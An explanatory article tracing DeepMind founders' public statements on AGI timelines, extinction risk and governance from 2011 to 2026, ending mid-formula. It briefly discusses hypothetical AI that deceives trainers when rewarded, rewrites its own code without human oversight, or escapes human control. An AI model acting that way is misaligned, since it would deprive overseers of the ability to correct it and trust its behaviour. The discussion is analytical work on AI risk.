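# What DeepMind's founders said in public about the risks and governance of AGI, 2014–2023

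## The three founders and the record of their statements

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another in-house research group, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. From the start the founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which TIME defined in a 2023 profile of Legg as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. While they worked towards it, they spoke in public about the harm it might cause and what companies and governments should do to prevent that harm. They did not always agree, and for part of the time they did not all work for the same company.

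Two more terms recur in their statements. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, so it is more capable than AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. By this definition, an AI accident that killed a hundred thousand people would be catastrophic but not existential.

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. According to TIME, Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, a former boss. Legg has not treated AGI as a sharp threshold. In 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. In *The arrival of AGI* (2025), a podcast episode, he distinguished "minimal" from "full" AGI and gave a timeline for each. Any forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore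 depends a good deal on how the speaker defines it.

### Posts and dates

Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former child chess prodigy, was DeepMind's chief executive. Legg, a New Zealander whose doctoral thesis was called "Machine Super Intelligence", was chief scientist. Suleyman was chief product officer at first and became head of applied AI after the sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google recruits DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to join its AI team* (2019).

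Suleyman's route into the field differed from the other founders'. In a conversation published with Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, he told the investor Reid Hoffman that he had left a philosophy degree at Oxford to start a charity, then worked in local government and on conflict resolution. He said that in 2009 he had helped convene one strand of the Copenhagen climate negotiations, which ended without the agreement he had hoped for. He came away struck by how hard it is to reach consensus on a large international problem, and decided he wanted to work in technology.

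The three founders differed greatly in how much they spoke in public. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) described Suleyman as a key public face of the company who dealt with officials. Legg gave far fewer talks and interviews than the other two, although he led the work on AI safety, as Sam Shead of Business Insider remarked in a January 2017 article that NZEDGE republished as *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Legg's long silences do not imply a lack of concern.

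Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January 2014 but would not disclose the price. Press reports put it at $400 million to $500 million, according to the AFP story *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014); Greylock later put it at $650 million. The Guardian's report that day, archived by News Sniffer, repeated a claim by unnamed sources that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal.

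Suleyman left DeepMind in stages. Turner and Bergen reported in August 2019 that he was on leave after controversy over some of the projects he led. On 5 December 2019 Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, announced that Suleyman was leaving DeepMind for a job at Google, where he became a vice president working on AI products and policy. Advanced Television's *DeepMind founder leaves Google* (2022) reported that Suleyman left Google in January 2022 for the venture capital firm Greylock. By March 2022 he and Hoffman had launched a start-up, Inflection AI, and NBC Miami reported that month that it was recruiting staff from Google and Meta. His book *The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023, as Masters of Scale's *Mustafa Suleyman* notes. Throughout 2023 he was therefore speaking as the head of another AI developer. He could describe DeepMind's early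 years from experience, but he no longer spoke for it and had no part in its decisions.

In March 2024 Microsoft made a deal with Inflection that Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, described as the most important non-acquisition in AI. Suleyman moved to Microsoft as chief executive of Microsoft AI, and he still held that post on 1 December 2026, when The News International published *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

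Hassabis and Legg stayed. When Google merged its two laboratories on 20 April 2023, Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Legg became chief AGI scientist, a title he still had in December 2025. Hassabis gave up his title on 5 August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, would run the laboratory as senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and does not have the title of chief executive himself (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Journalists therefore called Hassabis the chief executive in July 2026 and Kavukcuoglu the laboratory's chief in November.

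### What Legg said in 2011

The best-known statement about extinction by any of the founders predates DeepMind's sale to Google. It comes from 2011, when Legg answered written questions from Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts about AI risk. AI Impacts, which collects AI forecasts, has catalogued the series. Kruel introduced Legg as an AI researcher and did not mention DeepMind, then about a year old.

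Kruel asked whether AI outweighed other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology. Legg replied that it was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted to knowing little about pathogens. Kruel also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg wrote that he thought extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He put the probability of extinction within a year at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

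People have quoted this answer badly. Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* presented the sentence about eventual extinction as Legg's view that his own team's advances could wipe out the human race, and left out the distinction he made next. Shead's article for the same outlet included it. Kruel had asked about an AI that somebody had built badly, so Legg's range of 5% to 50% is not an estimate of the overall chance that AGI kills everyone. That chance also depends on how likely developers are to build AGI badly, and Legg gave no number for this.

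Elsewhere in the interview, Legg said he thought prolonged suffering caused by a machine was quite unlikely, because he reasoned that a superintelligence that decided to get rid of humanity would do so efficiently. He expected the people who understood a human-level system to scale it well beyond human ability, after which it would probably start to improve itself. He did not know how fast that would go; it might be very fast, or diminishing returns might make it impossible.

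When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a thing safe without some grounded idea of how it would work. This view was convenient for him, since he had just founded a company to build AGI, and a critic could answer that researchers can study a design and verify its safety without building the finished system. But he had reasons for it, since researchers in 2011 did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it.

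He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he feared that greater awareness could lead to an arms race if large companies or governments began, in his words, "to secretly panic".

### The forecast for human-level AI

Kruel asked each expert by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no war or disaster got in the way. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. The middle figure is the "50% by 2028" that TIME quoted in 2023.

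Legg had explained the reasoning behind his dates two years earlier, in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). He argued that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, since supercomputers were on course for about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. The open question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged that the brain appeared to use a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, that computer scientists already understood fairly well. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to fill its role.

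From this, Legg estimated 2025 as the most likely year for AGI and 2028 as the expected value, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, objected that to justify such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar estimates, but conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample. This concession weakens the case for a forecast this precise but does not affect the argument about computing power.

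On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving the prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average of the possible years, weighted by probability. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. In a log-normal distribution the three always differ, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take a very long time, and the long tail of late dates raises the mean.

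The sizes of the gaps follow from the formulas. Let T be the number of years still to wait, and suppose that the logarithm of T follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then:

- mode of T = exp(μ − σ²)
- median of T = exp(μ)
- mean of T = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Legg did not say what date he was counting from. If he was counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16. Dividing the third formula by the first gives σ² = ⅔ × ln(16/13), or about 0.14. The median is then just under 15 years away, or about 2027.

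The interview and the blog post differ by roughly a year on the 50% date, a negligible gap in a forecast of this kind. They differ much more on the 90% date, which Legg gave Kruel as 2050 and which the curve in the post implies is about 2036. He probably did not take his interview answers from the curve. Anyone who cites him as confident of AGI by the mid-2030s is relying on the blog post, because his interview answers allow for a much later arrival.

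The December post also contained a forecast that was easier to check. Legg expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by which he meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems that were new to it. Nobody had built quite that by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, came close in 2022. The year he considered most likely for AGI has now passed, and in August 2026 Hassabis was still telling staff that it felt "close at hand".

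### What each kind of source can show

A date or motive that someone supplies years afterwards is weaker evidence than a document from the time, as Legg's forecast shows. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made the 2028 prediction more than two decades before, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and had not changed his mind. But in the 2009 post he wrote that his prediction had been 2025 for the previous ten years, and that he reached 2028 that year by trying to be more exact. The discrepancy is small and his recollection is right in substance, since he has expected AGI in the second half of the 2020s for most of his adult life.

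Hassabis has given different reasons for the 2023 merger. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), he told staff that the two laboratories would build more capable AI "safely and responsibly" and that this called for greater speed and simpler decisions. Nearly three years later, in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said that even Google had lacked the computing power for two frontier projects. Both reasons may well be true, but he was more candid about competition in the second, while the first shows what he was willing to put in writing at the time. Company announcements usually have such gaps. When Hassabis wrote about Suleyman's departure in 2019, he praised Suleyman's work on data centres and hospitals but did not mention the leave.

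An interview from the period is the best evidence of what one founder thought, provided the record includes the question as well as the answer. The confusion over Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" comes almost entirely from people repeating his reply without the condition in Kruel's question.

A jointly signed essay, such as the one from 2015, is a stronger commitment because each signatory accepted the whole text. It is a poor guide to individual opinion, since co-authors settle on wording they can all accept and readers cannot tell who wanted which sentence. Signing an open letter commits a person to even less. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who signed it endorsed that ranking but could still think the probability of extinction was 1% or 50%, and favour or oppose any particular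 law.

Conference programmes are the weakest evidence. They show that a founder was due to appear on a given day and panel, perhaps under a given title. Establishing what he said requires a recording or a participant's notes.

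## How dangerous AGI is, and how soon it may come

People arguing about whether DeepMind's founders feared AGI tend to conflate three claims: that AGI could be catastrophic, that it is near, and that its dangers deserve attention now. Each can be true without the others. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years may still want research on its dangers to start today, and someone who expects it next year may think it will be harmless. Many of the founders' statements that sound contradictory are about different claims, though a few do conflict.

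### Decades to prepare

In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) answered a question from the website Edge about machines that think. They called the potential benefits "vast", provided people applied the technology with care. They complained about doomsday images in the media and about people who thought human-level AI was imminent. They thought the remaining technical problems were hard and would take "a generation of talented researchers" to solve, which would at least give the field time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions".

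The founders therefore denied that AGI was near but said that its safety already deserved thought. They were vague about catastrophe and did not mention extinction. "A generation" is vague too. If it means 25 years, they were pointing to about 2040, whereas Legg had published a forecast that gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. He could sign the essay in good conscience, since his forecast left an even chance of a later date. But readers of the essay would not have guessed that he thought AGI was as likely as not within thirteen years.

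The founders took comfort in expecting a long wait for AGI, but that comfort also depended on researchers using the time to work on safety. In October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been hard to hire anyone for AGI safety. DeepMind's first safety recruit, in about 2013, agreed to do the work only part-time because he feared that dropping everything else would hurt his career.

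Suleyman was more dismissive at a Bloomberg conference in June 2015. According to Business Insider's *Google*, he called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and complained that it had overshadowed the debate. He said AI would be a powerful tool that people control and whose capabilities they limit, as they do with washing machines and tractors. He then spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought were more worth worrying about.

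The washing machine comparison is a weak claim about danger, whereas calling a subject a distraction is a judgement about how much attention it deserves. A washing machine has no goals and cannot plan. People who worry about AGI doubt that anyone could control a machine that has goals and can plan, so comparing AGI to a washing machine assumes the point in dispute.

In September 2015, Hassabis told the BBC's Kamal Ahmed, in *Google's Demis Hassabis*, that there were valid concerns and that people should debate them now, "decades before there's anything that's actually of any potential consequence". He thought the Terminator films were extremely unrealistic, but he worried about "unintended things", meaning something the builders had missed. He expected it to take another decade of research to learn what values machines should have, and for that reason he thought it was too early to regulate.

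At the British Museum that November, Hassabis said that human-level AI was "many decades away" but that the debate should start at once (Bell, 2015, *Will smart machines out-create us?*). An audience member brought up the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Hassabis replied that he had talked to Hawking at length and thought Hawking was "quite reassured". By 2017, however, Hawking was telling The Times that the world needed some form of world government, partly to stop AI from killing people unintentionally.

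Suleyman's estimates were similar to Hassabis's. In December 2016 he told a technology conference in London that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which misstates his job title.

In 2017 Hassabis criticised Bill Gates, Elon Musk and other famous outsiders for their comments on AI. He said it was unhelpful for people who were brilliant in their own fields to speak about something they "actually know very little about", because their fame amplified what they said and the fear drove away reasoned debate. Yet in the same report, International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, he said the real danger was a self-improving "seed" that would let an AI rewrite its own source code without human oversight. Hawking had warned of almost the same thing in 2014. He and Hassabis disagreed more about how soon it might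 happen and how to discuss it in public than about what could go wrong.

Hassabis had a point about expertise, since people who build AI systems know more than others about how advanced those systems are. But they also have a commercial reason to calm the public. The objection became much weaker in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, began to voice the same fears. According to TIME, both had thought Legg's forecast pretty crazy but now expected human-level AI within five to 20 years.

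### What they hoped AGI would do

The founders nearly always discussed the dangers together with the benefits, which were their reason for building AGI. In his 2015 lecture Hassabis said DeepMind aimed to solve intelligence and then use it "to help us solve everything else", and admitted that this might sound fanciful. He gave Ahmed the examples of disease, healthcare, climate change and physics, where machines could find patterns in more data than any scientist can read. Legg told TIME in 2023 that an extremely capable and ethical system could help with many of the world's problems. He also said he did not know what life would look like if people survived the development of superintelligence. By June 2026 Hassabis expected ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

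Google DeepMind's best evidence for such hopes comes from systems that are not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, led to the drug company Isomorphic Labs. By October 2026 Isomorphic had raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors and was planning its first human trials. But Legg told Patel that projects like AlphaFold "are not really feeding into AGI". If he is right, AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up science and also that some of the benefits do not require AGI, so a critic could argue for building only the narrow tools. Hassabis might answer that other benefits do require it. He wants to work out the next level of physics with an AGI system and some great human scientists, and a protein model would be no use for that.

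### The extinction statement

In May 2023 all three founders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. By signing, they affirmed that AI might cause extinction and that this deserves attention now, but they took no position on when AGI would arrive. Hassabis and Legg appear on the list of signatories under their Google DeepMind titles, and Suleyman appears as chief executive of Inflection AI. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that Suleyman signed.

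Hassabis later said that he had thought hard before signing and would have liked another sentence about the benefits. He thought nobody knew how large the risk was or when it might come, but that it was not zero. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. He had in mind Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was confident that there was a safe way to build AI and that developers would therefore build it that way. Hassabis answered that nobody yet knew what the safe way was, and that even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop other people from building AI the wrong way.

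The point about other people is the stronger of the two because it holds even if the technical problem turns out to be easy. It also applies to Google DeepMind, since a laboratory cannot protect the world from others' carelessness just by being careful itself.

Hassabis went further than calling the risk "not zero" and said he suspected it was significant. He called himself a cautious optimist and expected things to go well if developers had time to do the work properly. He gave this account well after May 2023, so it is imperfect evidence of his motives at the time, though his wish to mention the benefits is consistent with the 2015 essay.

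His estimates varied more in 2023. On 2 May he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade" away, as Fortune (2023) reported. By October he was speaking of "a decade away plus". He may have had a looser standard in mind in May, when he was talking about "very capable, very general systems", or he may have had no firm date. Even the October estimate was much shorter than "many decades".

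### Legg's odds

Legg believed all three claims in 2023, much as he had in 2011. He repeated to Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved alignment by then. Alignment is the problem of getting powerful AI systems to behave as their makers intend. Legg used to raise the likely date of AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

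Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% and the chance of solving alignment by then at 70%. If the two outcomes were independent, the chance of having AGI by 2028 with alignment still unsolved would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. If they are not independent, it could be anything from 0 to 30%. Legg has a reason to think it is below 15%, because he believes that a reliably ethical system needs good reasoning and a good understanding of the world, which AGI also needs. But the calculation counts it as a success even if AGI arrives in 2026 and the solution only in 2028. These figures don't give the probability of extinction, because Legg did not tell either interviewer how likely an unaligned AGI would be to end in disaster.

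Legg explained his optimism to Patel. He said that trying to contain or limit a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", which is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's assurance in 2015 that people would limit what AI could do. Legg thought developers had to make the system ethical from the start. He compared the language models of 2023 to someone who blurts out the first thing that comes to mind. He wanted AI systems to reason as people do when they face a hard moral choice, by listing the options, working out what would follow from each and judging the results against their values before acting. He also wanted people to check that reasoning.

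Patel objected that people fear a superhuman system that understands ethics perfectly well but cares about something else, and that few expect it to misunderstand ethics. He asked why a model trained on Mao as well as the moral philosophers would follow the principles its developers prefer. Legg answered that developers must specify the principles and then check that the system follows them at least as well as a group of human experts would. Patel asked whether rewarding good behaviour might teach a system to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement "does have some dangerous aspects" and thought it more robust to inspect the system's reasoning.

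The difficulty then lies in the inspection, which works only if the reasoning people read is the reasoning that produces the behaviour. Legg offered no proof that it would be, and he conceded that getting a system to learn the right values in the first place was "the challenge". His 70% was a hunch about how the research would go. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that the same dangers justified halting development. Legg acknowledges that the danger is enormous, and he and Colson disagree mainly about whether anyone should go ahead at such odds.

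### Suleyman and the "distraction"

Suleyman's statements are the hardest to reconcile. Less than four months after the extinction statement, he told MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction". Confino (2023) reported in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* that Suleyman thought there were "101 more practical issues" to discuss, such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. In August 2023, Leong (2023) had already asked other users of an online forum where he stood, in *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*. One of them listed his signature on the statement alongside a post from that summer in which he had called CNN's coverage of AI risk "unhinged".

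Suleyman could consistently have believed that the danger was real and that it took up too much of the debate. His interview with Rob Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours as *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* in the week his book came out, supports this reading. He told Wiblin that people misusing AI was the immediate problem, and that AI slipping out of human control was perhaps ten years off. He used ten years only to mean the medium term, since he thought everyone was bad at such estimates. But he put "a nontrivial percentage" on some kind of existential threat within that time.

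Suleyman complained that talk of superintelligence had failed to persuade officials, who decided the subject was too speculative for them, whereas national security people listened when he talked about misuse. He said that people who barely knew the term AGI had heard of the paperclip story, a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make paperclips. When Wiblin pressed him, Suleyman called misalignment "a super critical issue", said he wanted ten times as many people working on it, and explained that he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly".

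He also repeatedly raised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI modifies and improves its own code. He mentioned it in Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* on 7 September 2023, when asked about the next ten years. In Confino's article, which has the "bonkers" remark in its headline, he suggested that governments might license recursive self-improvement as they do the handling of anthrax.

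The extinction statement was itself meant to draw attention to the danger, which undercuts this defence. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and the Center for AI Safety published it to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks. Someone who thinks it a tactical mistake to talk about extinction in public should not sign such a statement. The timing is also awkward. Suleyman told Wiblin that talk of superintelligence had been premature as late as 2020, but that the case was now easy to make because anyone could try a chatbot and imagine one a hundred times better. Within about two weeks he was again calling the subject a distraction. "Has been" might refer to earlier years, but he went on to list what people "should all be talking about", which was plainly advice for the present.

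His use of "existential" adds to the confusion. A LessWrong post, *Book review*, quotes *The Coming Wave* on technologies that "could present an existential threat to nation-states". States can collapse without humanity dying out, so this danger differs from the one in the extinction statement. He may have meant something similar when he spoke to Wiblin of "some kind of existential threat", although he had just been discussing runaway self-improvement.

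Suleyman also had a business interest in the matter, because his company, Inflection, planned to train models 100 times larger than the best of the day within 18 months. Since he put the danger of runaway AI a decade away, he could warn about it and keep building. He told Wiblin that such a training run was not dangerous, and that others would build the models if he held back.

Through 2023, Suleyman was fairly consistent in saying that the danger was real and perhaps a decade off. He was inconsistent about how much attention it deserved, because he signed a statement that gave extinction a higher priority than he gave it in interviews. His 2015 remarks are also hard to reconcile with his later ones. Either he changed his mind about how controllable AI would be, or he simplified for a conference audience. In 2023 he told Wiblin that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence,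 but by December 2025, at Microsoft, he was describing to Bloomberg (2025) "a vision of humanist superintelligence", which he presented as part of the company's tradition of being careful.

### From decades to years

Hassabis's forecast has moved much further than Legg's. In 2015 he put AGI "many decades" away, which suggests 2045 or later. In April 2026 he thought there was a very good chance of it within five years. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*) that he still broadly expected it around 2030, but that 2029 was possible because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away (reported by 澎湃新闻 and in Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). That means 2028 or 2029, thirteen or fourteen years after he told Ahmed there were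 decades to prepare.

Legg still gives even odds for 2028, now for what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. This is close to the definition he gave Patel in 2023, so he has not kept the date by loosening the definition. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which sounds more like Legg's full version. If so, Hassabis now gives an earlier date than Legg, the reverse of their previous positions.

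In 2015 the founders wanted an early debate because they thought there was plenty of time to get the answers right, but in May 2026 Hassabis wanted safety work to accelerate because he thought society had only a few years left. He admitted to Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" words to make governments and economists take AGI seriously, so his language that month is better evidence of the urgency he wanted people to feel than of a precise date for AGI.

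In the same interview he talked about recursive self-improvement, the danger he had singled out in 2017. So far he saw only a "soft" form of it, in which coding agents make engineers more productive. But he said all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on it, and that it would speed up research and bring new risks.

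## Cooperation and regulation: Puerto Rico, Asilomar and the CERN proposal

Between 2015 and 2017 the founders mostly looked to other researchers to help guard against careless rivals, through two conferences, an open letter and a list of principles. By 2023 Hassabis and Suleyman also wanted governments and international bodies to intervene.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. All three DeepMind founders sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee, according to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

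On the Sunday morning, Hassabis gave one of three talks on how and when people might create human-level AI. The organisers left questions about machines' goals and ethics until the afternoon, when Legg sat on a panel about the "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in ability that might follow once AI can improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was also on the panel, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the same session. Suleyman appears in the group photograph. The programme lists no slot for him, but it does not name every panellist.

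The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They posted slides from the other two speakers in Hassabis's session but none from him, so the programme lists only his subject, without any forecast. Organising the conference is still better evidence of the founders' views than attending it would be. A year after selling their company to Google, they helped organise a meeting that included three hours on whether an intelligence explosion was possible and what to do about it. They could have done so without sharing Bostrom's or Musk's fears. Suleyman, who was also on the organising committee, called existential risk a distraction five months later.

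An open letter came out within days. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported on 11 January that more than 70 researchers had signed, including all three founders. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction, regulation or competition between developers. Yann LeCun, who thought the danger slight, also signed it, so a signature does not by itself show that the signer thought the danger serious.

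Besides signing the letter, Hassabis gave feedback on the research agenda attached to it, for which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who drafted the agenda, thanked him among many others. AI Magazine printed the letter in December 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with all three founders among its ten listed authors. This does not show that they wrote any of it, since the ten names are the first ten on the Institute's list of signatories, in the same order, and the magazine probably took them from there.

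### Asilomar and the race between developers

The Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the schedule. On 6 January Suleyman joined a panel on how AI automates and augments work. The next morning Hassabis gave a talk on creating human-level AI and sat on a panel on the same subject with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In the afternoon session on superintelligence, Legg gave a talk and then discussed technical safety research on a panel with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. Hassabis joined Musk, Bostrom and six others on the session's other panel, which discussed what would probably happen if people succeeded in building AGI.

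The Institute published recordings only with the speaker's approval. Its schedule links to Bostrom's talk on superintelligence but not to Legg's, so Hassabis's views at Asilomar are much better documented than Legg's.

Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* includes extracts from Hassabis's afternoon panel. Asked for a core challenge to tackle now, Hassabis chose coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers start to cut corners. He argued that they would cut corners on safety because it does not make a system more capable and may even hold it back. He expected coordination to be a hard problem once national governments were involved. He also thought people had given too little attention to how many AIs there should be and who would set their goals.

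Hassabis proposed that the most capable developers agree on safety procedures. He added that they might agree to verify their systems, and that this might take three years. These quotations are approximate, as the extracts are full of typing errors, such as "Eric Rinolson" for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Hassabis's exact words are in the Institute's video of the panel.

Bostrom, by contrast, doubted that anyone could do much about the speed of AI progress, and hoped the leading developer would be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months. A developer with a six-month lead can spend six months on checks without being overtaken, but to spend three years it needs either a three-year lead or rivals who also wait. Hassabis's plan therefore depended on an agreement, and in the extracts he did not explain what would make anyone keep it. Longer, more thorough checks would make such an agreement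 harder to maintain, because a developer that secretly carried on would gain more time on its rivals, up to three years under Hassabis's plan.

The conference also produced the 23 Asilomar principles. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers compiled a draft from existing reports, revised it after surveying participants, had small groups rework it at the meeting and then surveyed everyone again. They kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The fifth principle, in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), closely resembles Hassabis's argument: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another principle, on an "AI arms race", concerns autonomous weapons, not competition to build AGI.

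Hassabis signed the Asilomar principles, and the Future of Life Institute named him as a signatory when it announced that California's legislature had endorsed them. The announcement did not mention Legg or Suleyman, but it named only a dozen or so of more than 3,800 signatories, so they may also have signed. Signing demanded little of a company in any case, because the principle on races does not define corner-cutting and nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories cooperated.

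### From "too early" to an international auditor

At this stage Hassabis was relying on developers, partly because he thought governments would not know what to do. In September 2015 he told Ahmed that it was "much too early to think about regulation" and compared AI with embryology, where there was "physical stuff" that a society could look at and decide whether it wanted. He said AI was much harder to define, so he wanted a decade of research first.

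So he was asking to delay regulation and did not reject it in principle. The delay suited his company, but he was right that rules written in 2015 could easily have been aimed at the wrong systems. Nobody was then selling chatbots built on large language models, which dominated the debate in 2023. The argument is weaker against modest rules, because a government can require developers to report accidents or describe their safety tests without knowing what values a machine should have.

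Hassabis changed his position about two years ahead of his own schedule. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) is an interview with him published in the Guardian on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and that "We can't afford the same delay with AI." He proposed three international bodies, to be set up one after another.

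He wanted to begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC does no research of its own, but scientists from many countries assess published climate research for it and write reports that governments use in negotiations. After that he wanted "a Cern for AI safety". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from around the world work on experiments and member states share the cost of accelerators that few of them could afford alone. The last step would "maybe" be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The three bodies would therefore report on AI, study how to make it safe and audit the people building it.

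Hassabis told The Guardian that none of these comparisons was "directly applicable". The IPCC is an awkward model for acting quickly, because it dates from 1988 and the slow response to climate change that he complained about happened while it was publishing its reports. He would presumably answer that an agreed account of the science has to come first. That was reasonable in 2023, because prominent researchers disagreed about whether AI posed an existential risk at all.

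A week earlier, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had also called for an IPCC-style panel on AI. British officials liked the idea but reportedly wanted the United Nations to set it up. Two founders who now ran competing companies had thus agreed on a first step, but it was the one that would restrict them least, because a panel that writes reports cannot stop a company from acting. That September, Suleyman also suggested that governments might license recursive self-improvement, which would have restricted companies more because a government can refuse a licence.

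Google DeepMind staff had studied such bodies before Hassabis gave his interview. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which had three of them among its eleven authors, compared four possible institutions that July. One was an expert commission resembling the IPCC. Ho and colleagues warned that politics could distort its work and that it would have little research on advanced AI to draw on. Another was an "AI Safety Project", for which they cited CERN as a precedent. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. They doubted whether companies would grant it enough access, and whether it was worth drawing safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the most advanced systems.

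They compared their third institution, which would set standards and might monitor compliance, with the IAEA among others. One of their figures shows how hard an inspector's job could be. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a model costs C to train today, the cost of matching it after t years is then

C × 10^(−t/2)

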